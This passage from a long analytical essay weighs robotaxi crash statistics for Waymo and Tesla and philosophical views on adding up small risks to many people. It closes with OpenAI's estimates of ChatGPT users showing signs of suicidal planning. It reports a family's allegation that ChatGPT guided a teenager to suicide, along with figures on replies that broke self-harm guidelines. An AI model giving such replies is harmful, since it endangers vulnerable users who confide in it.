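On 14 September 2025, a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, was slowing to turn right into a car park and giving way to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist ran into its rear left corner. He fell into the next lane, where a passenger car struck him, according to the federal report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports that the driver of that car fled.

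The third death, in Dallas in August 2026, is less clear. Police said that a man walked into the road late at night, that an SUV hit him and knocked him into the opposite lane, and that a Waymo then hit him. Waymo told CBS News (*Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*) that its car had already detected the man and slowed to about 5 miles an hour, and that he struck its left rear. The investigation was still open when CBS News reported the death. If the first impact killed him, the Waymo's actions made no difference.

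The count could soon change. On 16 November 2026, a fast-moving car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix, and the car's driver was taken to hospital in a critical condition, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

Waymo does not claim to have shown that it reduces deaths. It says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it counts deaths only as part of wider categories. Two of the three deaths occurred within the 271.3 million miles, and human drivers at the national rate would have about 2.9 deaths over that distance. Two deaths are consistent with a long-run rate anywhere between 0.09 and 2.7 per 100 million miles, so Waymo's rate could be anywhere from a twelfth of the national rate to more than twice that rate.

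Even this comparison is unfair to Waymo. It counts a death against the company whenever a Waymo was involved in the crash, while the national rate counts each death once, no matter how many vehicles were involved. If human drivers were counted the way Waymo is, the San Francisco pile-up would count as a fatal crash for every driver in it.

We could instead count only deaths that a Waymo caused. There appear to have been none, so the rule of three puts the upper bound at 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. But the human rate includes deaths that the other driver caused. A fair comparison would exclude those too, which would bring the human rate below Waymo's upper bound.

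If the total stayed at three deaths, Waymo would need about 720 million miles in all to show with 95% confidence that its crash death rate was below the national rate. At 4 million miles a week, roughly its pace in mid-2026, reaching that mileage would take a little over two more years.

Serious injuries have fallen so much that deaths have probably fallen too, but we can't infer by how much. Two of Waymo's three serious crashes were presumably the fatal ones in San Francisco and Tempe. That is a far higher share than we would expect among human drivers' serious crashes, but with only three crashes it may well be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that careful driving prevents the crashes a robotaxi can control and leaves those in which someone else drives into it very fast, which are more likely to kill.

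Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the company's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results show that the software would not repeat those drivers' mistakes, but they cannot show how often it would make fatal mistakes of its own.

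### Tesla's shorter record

Tesla's nearly 2 million unsupervised miles are less than 1% of Waymo's total. The table shows the expected outcomes for human drivers over 2 million miles, based on the rates Waymo uses for human drivers in Austin and on the national death rate.

| Outcome over 2 million miles | Expected of human drivers |
|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | 6.5 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 0.34 |
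| Deaths | 0.02 |

If Tesla's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, there would still be a 71% chance of no serious crash in that distance, so we could conclude very little from the absence of one. Counting all injury crashes could begin to distinguish very safe cars from average ones. Cars with Waymo's injury rate in Austin would have had about one injury crash in that distance, compared with six or seven for average cars.

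In October 2026, Tesla moved the closing time of its Austin robotaxi service from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company was working on avoiding pets that are hard to see in the dark. A service that closes at 11 p.m. misses the hours when people crash most often, so comparing it with human driving around the clock would make it look safer than it is. Including the miles in which a second vehicle may have followed the robotaxi would have the same effect.

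Crash rates cannot be calculated from crash reports without mileage. IIHS had to base its rates on Waymo alone because no other company's mileage was available. A regulator that wanted to compare companies could start by requiring each one to publish its mileage by city, along with its hours of operation and any human monitoring.

### The case for starting early

If driverless cars are even slightly safer than people, every year of delay leads to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study in which releasing cars only marginally safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

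As a simplified example, suppose human drivers kill 36,000 people a year and automated cars could take over a tenth of the driving, which accounts for 3,600 of those deaths. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would save 360 lives a year, or 3,600 over ten years. If cars that are 90% safer arrive after those ten years either way, waiting for them would lead to 3,600 more deaths with no benefit. Early use may also bring the better cars sooner, because the companies learn from it.

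Early release could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays the better cars. At the same share of driving, those cars would save 3,240 lives a year. If a few terrible crashes led the public to reject automated cars altogether, and this delayed the better ones by 14 months, more people would die because of the delay than were saved in the ten years of early release. Nobody can predict such a reaction with much confidence, but two notorious crashes have already damaged public trust in automated cars.

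Regulators also have to know that the early cars are safer. If they were 10% more dangerous, the same policy would cause 3,600 more deaths over the decade. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing a 20% improvement from deaths alone would take 11 billion miles of driving, which would take Waymo over 50 years at its mid-2026 pace. A fleet that did a tenth of American driving would cover that distance in 12 days, but by then everyone would be exposed to the risk. The argument for early release is much stronger for a car that has already cut injuries by 80% in a smaller fleet than for one whose safety advantage is only a company forecast.

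### Koopman's objections

Koopman accepts that automated cars should be at least as safe as human drivers overall, but he does not think this is enough. His school-zone example showed how a good overall safety record can hide harm to one group, and he also objects to automated driving that would be considered negligent if a person did it. He adds that cheap, convenient cars may lead people to travel more, which would offset some of the safety gain.

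Waymo's figures are good evidence that its cars do not shift risk onto people outside them, at least for the groups it lists. Its cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93, 9 with cyclists against 65, and 8 with motorcyclists against 43. Waymo does not list children, wheelchair users or road workers separately. The 7 pedestrian crashes are also too few to break down by group, so the totals could hide a high risk to a small group.

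Driverless cars can have a good average safety record and still be unusually risky in particular situations, such as around school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. The Austin school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo's cars, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to correct the fault. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the repair had worked. Most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

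Nobody was hurt in the violations reported so far, so they add nothing to the injury figures. A human driver who passed a school bus 19 times would probably not be allowed to keep driving, even with an otherwise excellent record. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the fleet drives more in a week than most people do in several lifetimes. Human drivers also pass school buses. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that when a Waymo passed one in Austin on 12 January 2026, five other vehicles did too, according to federal investigators' preliminary findings.

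That incident also shows how hard it can be to say who was negligent, though the danger to the child on the pavement was the same whoever was at fault. The car stopped and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. If the signals were plain to see, a careful driver would have waited. The software had acted cautiously and the assistant made the mistake, but the company had designed a system in which a single wrong answer could send the car past the bus.

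A statistical test can be combined with a test of conduct. A company could have to show that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, and also answer for each dangerous act as a driver would. The objection to the second requirement is that it could keep a much safer fleet off the road until the company had corrected every fault, and people would die in ordinary crashes in the meantime. A regulator can reduce the number of these deaths by restricting the cars only where the fault matters, for example by keeping them away from schools when buses are running.

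Whether extra travel in Waymo's cars causes a net rise in injuries depends on how many of their miles replace human driving. Waymo's injury rate is 18% of the human rate, so its cars reduce injuries as long as more than 18 of every 100 miles they drive replace miles that someone would have driven. The other 82 could be empty trips between customers, or journeys that people would otherwise have made by a perfectly safe train. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. That threshold is wrong, because if none of the miles replaced human driving, any increase in driving would add injuries.

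Waymo therefore has a stronger case than it made in its reply, because at least a fifth of its miles very likely replace car journeys. The objection is much more serious for a car that is only 20% safer than human drivers. More than 80 of every 100 miles would have to replace human driving to make travel safer overall, and the empty miles between customers could be enough to keep the car below that share.

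### The legal tests in 2026

American federal regulators do not require a company to show a positive risk balance before it carries passengers. Waymo decides for itself when a new version is ready, after assembling a safety case to show that the car presents no "unreasonable risk". NHTSA requires crash reports, investigates possible defects and can seek a recall. It also exempts some vehicles from its usual design rules, including Zoox's purpose-built robotaxis. States can add their own limits, as California did on freeways.

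NHTSA can pursue Waymo over a defect in how its cars behave around school buses even though the company's injury rate is far below that of human drivers, and Waymo cannot defend itself by pointing to the lives it may have saved elsewhere. In practice, American law therefore already applies something close to Koopman's test of conduct, but only after the cars are on the road. It has no similar test for the total harm a fleet causes, so a fleet with an unremarkable defect record could in principle injure more people than human drivers do for some time before anyone stopped it.

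Britain's standard requires more before the cars are released. A regulator can apply the "careful and competent" driver test to a single situation by asking whether such a driver would have passed the bus or driven into the flood, which doesn't require knowing those drivers' death rate. Applying the test to a whole fleet is harder. Careful drivers occasionally make fatal mistakes, and nobody has measured how often, so officials would have to choose a rate themselves or accept an argument without one.

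### What the public will accept

Researchers can find out what risk people accept by asking them (stated preferences) or by observing the risks they already take (revealed preferences).

People's travel choices are limited evidence of what risks they accept, though they seem a better guide than stated opinions because people bear the consequences of their choices. Americans keep driving although about 100 of them die on the roads every day, and enough people pay for rides to keep Waymo's fleet covering millions of miles a week. But a choice shows what risk someone accepts only if they know the risk, and Waymo's passengers cannot know a death rate that Waymo itself cannot yet measure. Many drivers also have no other way to get to work. Their driving shows that they prefer the risk to losing their jobs, but they might still think 36,000 deaths a year are far too many.

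Passengers' choices are an even poorer guide to the limit for bystanders, since HSE found that people tolerate much less risk when others impose it on them. Surveys can include bystanders, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Suppose most people say automated cars should be five times as safe as human drivers. If cars that safe did all the driving in the United States, about 7,200 people would die each year. Some of the same people might reject the cars if told that machines would kill 7,200 people a year, but accept them if told that 29,000 fewer people would die.

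How safe people want driverless cars to be also depends on how safely they think they drive. Someone who believes they are twice as safe as average will want a car at least that safe before letting it drive. If most drivers believe this about themselves, most will ask for more safety than they need, since most drivers cannot be twice as safe as the typical driver. Their demand is reasonable given what they believe, so better information about their own driving might change it more than better information about the cars.

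A legal minimum of five times the safety of human drivers would bar a car that was twice as safe, although that car could save 18,000 lives a year if it did all the driving. People who name a high figure may be saying what they hope for, or what would make them comfortable as passengers, without wanting the government to ban every car that falls short. To learn whether they want a ban, survey researchers would have to ask about one and state how many more people could die under it.

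Both kinds of evidence can help a regulator predict whether the public will use the cars or turn against them after a crash, but they can't settle how much risk it is fair to impose on a pedestrian to make other people safer. Officials evidently consider more than the number of deaths. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after construction-zone incidents in which nobody had been hurt, and it would also take away the licence of a person who kept driving into road works, however few people that person had injured.

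## Whether small risks to many people may be added up

Suppose a company sells a portable heater to a million people. Each buyer saves $20 over the winter and faces a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a fault. If the risks are independent, the expected number of deaths is one, and there is a 63% chance that at least one buyer dies. Some philosophers think the company need only ask whether the heater is a good bargain for each buyer. Others think it must also be able to justify the sale to whoever dies.

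### The argument from each person's own bargain

The argument for ignoring the total is that each buyer's risk is tiny and the buyer's own saving outweighs it. Everyone affected could therefore accept the sale, and an act that everyone affected could accept does not wrong anyone. On this view, the company does nothing wrong by selling the heater, whether ten people buy it or a hundred million.

The bargain may be good for buyers and bad for other people. If the heater's fumes drift into the flat next door, the neighbours share the risk but not the saving. It may also be bad for some buyers, such as those with weak hearts, whose risk is far above the average.

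It is also doubtful that an act wrongs no one just because everyone could accept it. Someone who reads about the risk on the box and buys the heater has consented to the risk, but a buyer who was never told about it has not, even if they would have bought the heater anyway and the bargain was just as good. A buyer also cannot consent for a guest who sleeps in the heated room.

Even if everyone actually agrees to a risk, their agreement may count for little. Mongin (2016) calls unanimity "spurious" when people agree for different reasons, and argues that it then has no normative standing. Suppose half the buyers live in dry houses and believe the heater is dangerous only in damp ones, while the other half live in damp houses and believe it is dangerous only in dry ones. They all accept the heater because they think they are safe, but at least one group must be wrong.

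### Parfit on tiny chances

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that it is a mistake to ignore an act's possible effects just because they are very unlikely. He thought a tiny chance matters if the stakes are very high or if people take the chance very many times.

Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, conceded that people might reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million risk of causing a single death, but questioned whether a nuclear engineer could ignore an equally small risk of killing a million people. He applied similar reasoning to voting. Suppose one vote has a 1-in-100-million chance of deciding an election that affects 200 million people. For someone who cares about everyone equally, voting is then worth the trouble if the better candidate's victory would bring each person an average benefit that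 outweighs half the burden of voting.

A rare failure becomes common when there are enough opportunities for it. If 1,000 reactors each have 1,000 vital parts, and each part has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given day, an average of about one part will fail each day across all the reactors.

A man who lends his heater to a friend imposes a one-in-a-million risk once, and could reasonably not think about it. The heater company does not have the same excuse, because it imposes that risk a million times and decides for all the heaters together.

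Parfit's argument shows that the company must take the risk into account, but not how much the risk should count against other people's savings. *Small chance of disaster*, an article that applies expected utility theory to climate change, similarly argues that a slight chance of a great disaster may be the most important consideration in a decision, but that knowing whether it is requires a moral judgement about how bad the disaster would be.

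Parfit also thought that tiny or imperceptible harms to many people count. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts this conclusion but finds his three main arguments for it highly questionable. Her criticism does not apply to the heater case, where the chance is tiny but the harm is death.

Some philosophers deny that numbers matter even when a death is certain. John Taurek held that someone who could save either one person or many others should toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. According to *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, he wanted to show equal respect for each person. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replied that equal respect is why the larger number matters: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." This is a good answer when lives are at stake on both sides, but it doesn't settle whether saving a million people $20 each can outweigh a death.

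### The value of a statistical life

Cost-benefit analysts answer that question by measuring both sides in money. The value of a statistical life is the amount people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one death. The US Coast Guard explains that a value of $13.2 million means people want about $132 to accept a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, not that any particular person's life is worth $13.2 million.

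The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for transport policy analyses in 2025 prices. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. At $14.2 million, a one-in-a-million risk of death is valued at $14.20.

| | One buyer | One million buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on heating | $20.00 | $20.0 million |
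| Cost of the risk of death | $14.20 | $14.2 million |
| Net benefit | $5.80 | $5.8 million |

The heater is acceptable both for a single buyer and for all buyers together. If everyone has the same risk and the same saving, multiplying both by the number of buyers cannot turn a gain into a loss, so adding up the risks does not change the verdict.

The number of buyers matters when the company could make the heater safer, as it does under the ALARP test. Suppose a $5 million redesign would remove the fault. It would add $5 to the price of each heater if there are a million buyers, and $500 if there are 10,000. Each buyer would gain $14.20 worth of safety either way, so a selfish buyer would want the redesign at $5 but not at $500. The argument from each person's own bargain therefore doesn't show that the number of people exposed is irrelevant.

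Hardly anyone who accepts $14.20 for a one-in-a-million risk would accept $14.2 million for certain death, so the $14.2 million figure applies only to small risks. It also depends on what people can afford to pay. The Coast Guard tells its economists not to judge whether a regulation is justified by benefits and costs alone.

Officials can also change the result by assigning a different value to each life. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency has stopped counting the benefit of lives saved when it evaluates air-pollution rules. The agency previously valued each life at about $11.7 million. If that value is zero, preventing deaths cannot justify a rule's cost, however many deaths the rule prevents.

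### Consent and fair exchange

Suppose the heater's fumes endanger only the neighbours. A million buyers still save $20 each, and a million neighbours now face the one-in-a-million risk and save nothing. The totals remain $20 million against $14.2 million, so the heater still passes the cost-benefit test.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to this kind of reasoning in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), arguing that a gain to one person does not by itself justify exposing another to danger. He starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, though other considerations can override that right.

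If only consent could override this right, any one neighbour could stop a million people from using their heaters, and any pedestrian could stop all traffic. Officials could avoid the veto by asking what reasonable neighbours would agree to, but this would not show that the neighbours had actually consented.

Hansson's solution is a fair exchange of risks. Someone may expose another person to a risk if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger each other, but all of them gain from being able to drive. The heater owners' neighbours get no such exchange unless they own heaters too or gain in some other way. The buyers could pay each neighbour $14.20 and still be $5.80 better off, but a cost-benefit test doesn't require them to pay.

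Hansson's test is hard to apply because someone must decide which risks and benefits belong to the system. The company might reply that its neighbours enjoy cheap goods from thousands of other firms, each of which imposes small risks on somebody. The test excludes almost nothing if any benefit of modern life counts as a return for any risk, but it excludes a great deal, including flights over people who never fly, if each product must give every person it endangers a benefit in return. A regulator could still use the test to compare two arrangements, and it clearly counts against a product whose risks always fall on the same people while others get the benefits.

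### Contractualism and risks taken in advance

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it could reasonably be rejected by someone. People may object only on their own behalf, so a million small complaints do not add up to one large one. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) retells Scanlon's example of Jones, a worker who is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many millions are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

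Contractualists disagree about which complaints to compare when nobody knows who will be harmed. Those who take the ex ante view compare people's prospects before the act, so a one-in-a-million risk of death gives a person only a very weak complaint. Those who take the ex post view compare what people end up suffering, so anyone who dies has a complaint about the death itself.

Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with an example that *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes and criticises. A virus will kill a million children unless the government gives them one of the available vaccines.

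| Vaccine | Result | Strongest complaint, ex ante | Strongest complaint, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one leg paralysed | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a separate 0.1% chance of dying, and the rest are unharmed | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| 3 | 1,000 children, already identified, die, and the rest are unharmed | Certain death | Death |

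Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. Someone who holds the ex post view chooses Vaccine 1 over the other two, although this leaves a million children with a paralysed leg to prevent about 1,000 deaths.

Frick argues mainly by imagining that only one child, Ann, needs the vaccine. Rüger supposes that a healthy life is worth 10 to her, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 then gives her 8 for certain, and Vaccine 2 gives her 9.99 on average. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child, so the government can justify Vaccine 2 to each of them, including those who die, as the best choice for that child given what it knew at the time. By similar reasoning, the company may sell its heater to any number of people. Scanlon originally held the ex post view but later changed his mind, crediting an early version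 of Frick's article.

### Objections to the ex ante view

Rüger objects that the ex ante view can require someone to sacrifice one person to spare others a much smaller harm. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of thick glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose glass will crack and permanently disfigure the people inside. If you don't choose, he will kill everyone.

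Suppose a villain holds 26 hostages in separate boxes, one of which is weak. If he shoots at the weak box, the person inside dies. If he shoots at the others instead, the 25 people in them are disfigured. If you know that Zeta is in the weak box, any contractualist will tell you to save her. Now suppose nobody knows who is in which box. If death is worth 0, a disfigured life 9.5 and an unharmed life 10, each hostage has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Shooting at the weak box gives every hostage better prospects, so on the ex ante view, which judges an act by each person's prospects beforehand, you should let the person inside die.

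On Rüger's figures, the answer depends on the number of hostages. With n hostages:

weak box: 10 × (n − 1) ÷ n

other boxes: [10 + 9.5 × (n − 1)] ÷ n

The two are equal when n is 21. You should save the person in the weak box if there are 20 hostages but let that person die if there are 22, although the harm to each victim is the same. Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating", because a larger group lowers each member's chance of being the one who dies. That reply is consistent, but it will not satisfy someone who became a contractualist because they thought small harms to many people should not outweigh one person's death.

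Frick's view is also very protective of people whose names we know. Suppose a miner called Jones is trapped, and the money needed to rescue him could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue Jones, because he faces certain death and each of the others would have their risk cut by only two percentage points, even though the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 other miners, it would save 20. Frick concedes that we should let Jones die if there are enough other miners, and says that contractualists then need other principles, such as a concern for the total loss of life. This means the size of the population matters on his view as well.

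It can also be unclear what someone's prospects are. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the rule of choosing what is best for everyone in advance is not fully defined. In an example from Steuwer, a doctor must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, who have different diseases, and does not know who has which. The treatment is an even gamble for "Deborah" and for "Eric", but the doctor knows that it will help "the patient with disease x" and harm "the patient with disease y", who are the same two people.

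### The complaint of whoever dies

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2012), the economist Fleurbaey and the philosopher Voorhoeve argue that people's agreement in advance carries little weight when it depends on ignorance of the outcome. In one of their examples, a stranger can give two children one of two medicines to stop them going blind. Perfect sight is worth 1 to each child. The first medicine leaves both with moderately poor sight, worth 0.8. The second gives one child perfect sight and the other very poor sight, worth 0.65, and each child is equally likely to get the better result.

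The risky medicine is worth 0.825 to each child on average, so each child's guardian would choose it. But Teresa knows that one child will end up worse off than the other however the gamble turns out. If she knew which child it would be, she would choose the safe medicine for that child's sake. She would do this whichever child it was, so Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the safe medicine even before she knows.

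One objection is that Teresa overrides what both guardians want. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that the guardians agree only because neither knows the outcome, and that a fully informed guardian of the unlucky child would protest. They also deny that respect for autonomy requires Teresa to defer to people about medicine that belongs to her. They make an exception for someone, such as a doctor, whose job is to act for each person. The argument has less force against selling the heater than against a risk that officials impose, because the heater's buyers are spending their own money.

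The argument also requires Teresa to know that she would make the same choice in every possible outcome. With the heater, there is a 37% chance that nobody dies, in which case a ban would have cost a million people $20 each for nothing. Even with 100 million buyers, there is a minute chance that nobody dies. Someone could amend the principle to ignore very unlikely outcomes, but would then have to answer Parfit. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve acknowledge that their principle also does not settle cases where everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated, as with a fault that would kill all the users or none.

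The most common objection to the ex post view is that it would prohibit too much. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses an Amish farmer, Jeb, who never flies and loses an arm to debris from an aeroplane. The lifetime chance of this is one in a million, but ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, so about ten of them will suffer such an injury. Losing an arm is worse than missing a holiday abroad, so if contractualists compare the victim's loss with one passenger's loss, they have to prohibit air travel.

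Endörfer replies that compensation can meet the victim's complaint. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for Jeb's injury. If airlines pay that to everyone injured by debris, nobody has a strong complaint left and the planes can fly. Airlines could instead give each of the ten million people 50 cents in advance and pay Jeb nothing more. Both schemes cost about $5 million and are worth the same to each person beforehand. Endörfer objects that an ex ante contractualist therefore has no reason to prefer the scheme that helps Jeb, and he calls this indifference callous.

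A defender of the ex ante view might say we have a separate duty to help injured people. Endörfer answers that if this duty is as generous as full compensation, the ex post view also permits air travel, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage. If the duty covers only emergency care, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be.

Compensation works less well for deaths, because no payment can make a dead person as well off as before. The ex post view can still permit a product that causes deaths if it also prevents them. If a ban on heaters would lead someone to die of cold, that person has as strong a complaint as someone killed by a heater, and Scanlon let the larger number decide when complaints are equal. The view does not permit a product that kills people if its only benefit is small savings of money.

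### The same expected deaths, arranged differently

Steuwer examines what the ex post view requires using four cases, the first three from a sequence by the philosopher Michael Otsuka. A comet is bringing a deadly pathogen to the United States. The government can stop it in one of two ways: either Bob Johnson, a man in Florida, will lose his leg, or 40 million Californians will each face a 1-in-40-million chance of death.

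| Case | How Californians might die | Chance that anyone dies | Likely toll if anyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | Dust kills the one person with a particular genetic predisposition | 100% | 1 |
| Wheel | A wheel picks one person at random | 100% | 1 |
| Guns | A separate randomly firing gun points at each person | 63% | 1 or 2 |
| Gas | A gas may turn toxic and kill everyone | 1 in 40 million | 40 million |

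Steuwer thinks the government should take Bob's leg in Dust but not in Wheel. In Dust, a particular Californian is already certain to die if the government releases the dust, and that person has a full complaint even though nobody knows who it is. In Wheel, no particular person is certain to die until the wheel stops. A heater that kills only people with an undiagnosed heart defect would be like Dust, and one that fails at random would be closer to Guns. The distinction is hard to apply when one heater in the warehouse is already faulty, because that heater is certain to be dangerous but does not yet have a buyer.

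On the ex post view, Wheel is as bad as Dust, because somebody will die in both. Gas is a problem for this view. If an ex post contractualist discounts a complaint by the chance that the harm will not happen, even the worst-off Californian's complaint in Gas has only one 40-millionth of its full strength, which makes it far weaker than Bob's. Gas is then permissible and Wheel is not, although the expected number of deaths is one in both. A fault that might kill everyone is therefore easier to justify than scattered deaths, which is the reverse of how regulators use F-N criteria.

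Ex post contractualists could treat the cases alike by adding up the Californians' 40 million weak complaints. But then it is hard to see why they should not also add up the football viewers' complaints and weigh them against Jones's. They might answer that even a tiny risk of death is more serious than annoyance. Steuwer replies that defenders of the ex ante view could use the same answer to protect the Californians in Wheel, which would remove a main reason for adopting the ex post view.

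In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with. A regulator who adopted it would still need to decide how much weight to give each.

### Equal treatment and the avoidance of disasters

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a preference for sharing risks equally can conflict with a wish to avoid disasters. Suppose a town must accept a risk of one expected death, and can either place it all on Ann or divide it between Ann and Ben as independent risks.

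| | Ann bears all the risk | Ann and Ben share it |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's chance of death | 100% | 50% |
| Ben's chance of death | 0% | 50% |
| Nobody dies | 0% | 25% |
| One person dies | 100% | 50% |
| Both die | 0% | 25% |

Sharing the risk is fairer, but it creates a 25% chance that both die. More generally, if Ann's risk is p and Ben's is q, the chance that both die is p × q. For a fixed total risk, this chance is highest when p and q are equal.

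Let u(n) stand for how good an outcome with n deaths is, and suppose that nothing else about the outcome matters. Someone who prefers to share the risk must then hold that:

¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1), so u(0) − u(1) > u(1) − u(2)

The second death must therefore matter less than the first. People who especially want to avoid disasters believe it matters more. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed a weighting that, if used as an exponent of 1.2, counts two deaths in one event as about 2.3. Placing all the risk on Ann would then score 1 and sharing it would score about 1.07, so under this weighting the town should single out Ann.

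A town could consistently share a risk equally and still consider two deaths more than twice as bad as one if it denied that only the number of deaths matters. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve discuss a view on which an equal chance has value of its own, so that Ann's death is less unfair if the risk was shared than if the town had singled her out. A town that held this view would have to decide how much extra risk of two deaths to accept for the sake of fairness.

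The conflict also depends on the risks being independent. Steuwer's wheel gives everyone the same risk and never kills more than one person. But hardly any real product works like that, because one customer's death doesn't protect the others.

### When the limit depends on the number of people

The table applies these views to the heater. Each buyer saves $20, and the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million. In the second row, the buyers split the $5 million cost of the redesign equally.

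| Risk per buyer at which the company must act | 10,000 buyers | 1 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop selling, on the ex ante view or by cost-benefit analysis | 1 in 710,000 | 1 in 710,000 | 1 in 710,000 |
| Pay for the redesign, on the same views | 1 in 28,400 | 1 in 2.84 million | 1 in 284 million |
| Expect a death, on the ex post view | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |

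The last row uses Endörfer's suggestion that a harm becomes foreseeable when each of n people faces a risk of about 1 in n. He also defines a foreseeable harm more strictly, as one that is almost certain to happen to somebody. At a risk of 1 in n, the chance that somebody is harmed is only 63%, and reaching 95% takes a risk of about 3 in n. On either reading, the permitted risk per person falls a hundredfold when the population grows a hundredfold. The limit therefore works like a national cap of between one and three expected deaths, unless the product also saves lives.

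Hansson's test gives no figure for acceptable risk, and a neighbour who gets nothing in return for bearing a risk has the same objection whether she is the only person exposed or one of a million. In Parfit's view, the company must count the risk to every additional person, but may also count what those people gain.

Under both the ex ante view and cost-benefit analysis, the company may keep selling an unchanged heater to any number of people at the same risk, but it must fix the fault once a repair becomes cheap enough. With 100 million buyers, the redesign would cost each of them five cents, and even a buyer who cared about nobody else would want it.

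## Chatbots, agents and advanced models

A chatbot's replies to someone who is thinking about suicide could contribute to that person's death, even though the chatbot controls no machinery. One teenager's family alleges that ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, guided him to take his own life, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. A court hearing such a claim has to decide what caused one death, but a regulator who wants to limit the risk also has to know how many such deaths occur among all the chatbot's users. OpenAI has published a figure that doesn't measure this rate but is easy to mistake for it.

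### What OpenAI measured

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. Some people belong to more than one of these groups.

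The 0.15% may include many false alarms. OpenAI says it must accept some of these to detect a useful share of the real cases. Suppose only 0.05% of users are planning suicide, and the system detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 other users. It would then flag about 0.145% of users, close to OpenAI's figure, and more than two thirds of those flagged would not be planning suicide. OpenAI says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

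The figure is also weekly. Over a whole year, the share of users who have these conversations is 0.15% if the same people have them every week, and 7.8% if different people have them each week.

OpenAI released the figures with an update to its GPT-5 model, which it developed with help from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI estimated that the update cut the share of replies that broke its guidelines on suicide and self-harm by 65%. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on these subjects, the new model followed the guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, found 52% fewer undesirable answers.

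These results are encouraging, but they don't show how many dangerous replies remain. OpenAI reported the 65% reduction but not the starting rate. It also chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The clinicians agreed on which replies were acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, and a reply that follows every guideline can still fail to help.

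### Why the share is not a death rate

Many of ChatGPT's users would die by suicide even if chatbots did not exist. If 1.2 billion people used a chatbot every week for a year, and 1 in 10,000 of them would have died by suicide that year without it, there would be 120,000 deaths even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. That is about 2,300 a week. Some of these people would probably confide in the chatbot shortly before they died, so their relatives would find distressing conversations on their phones.

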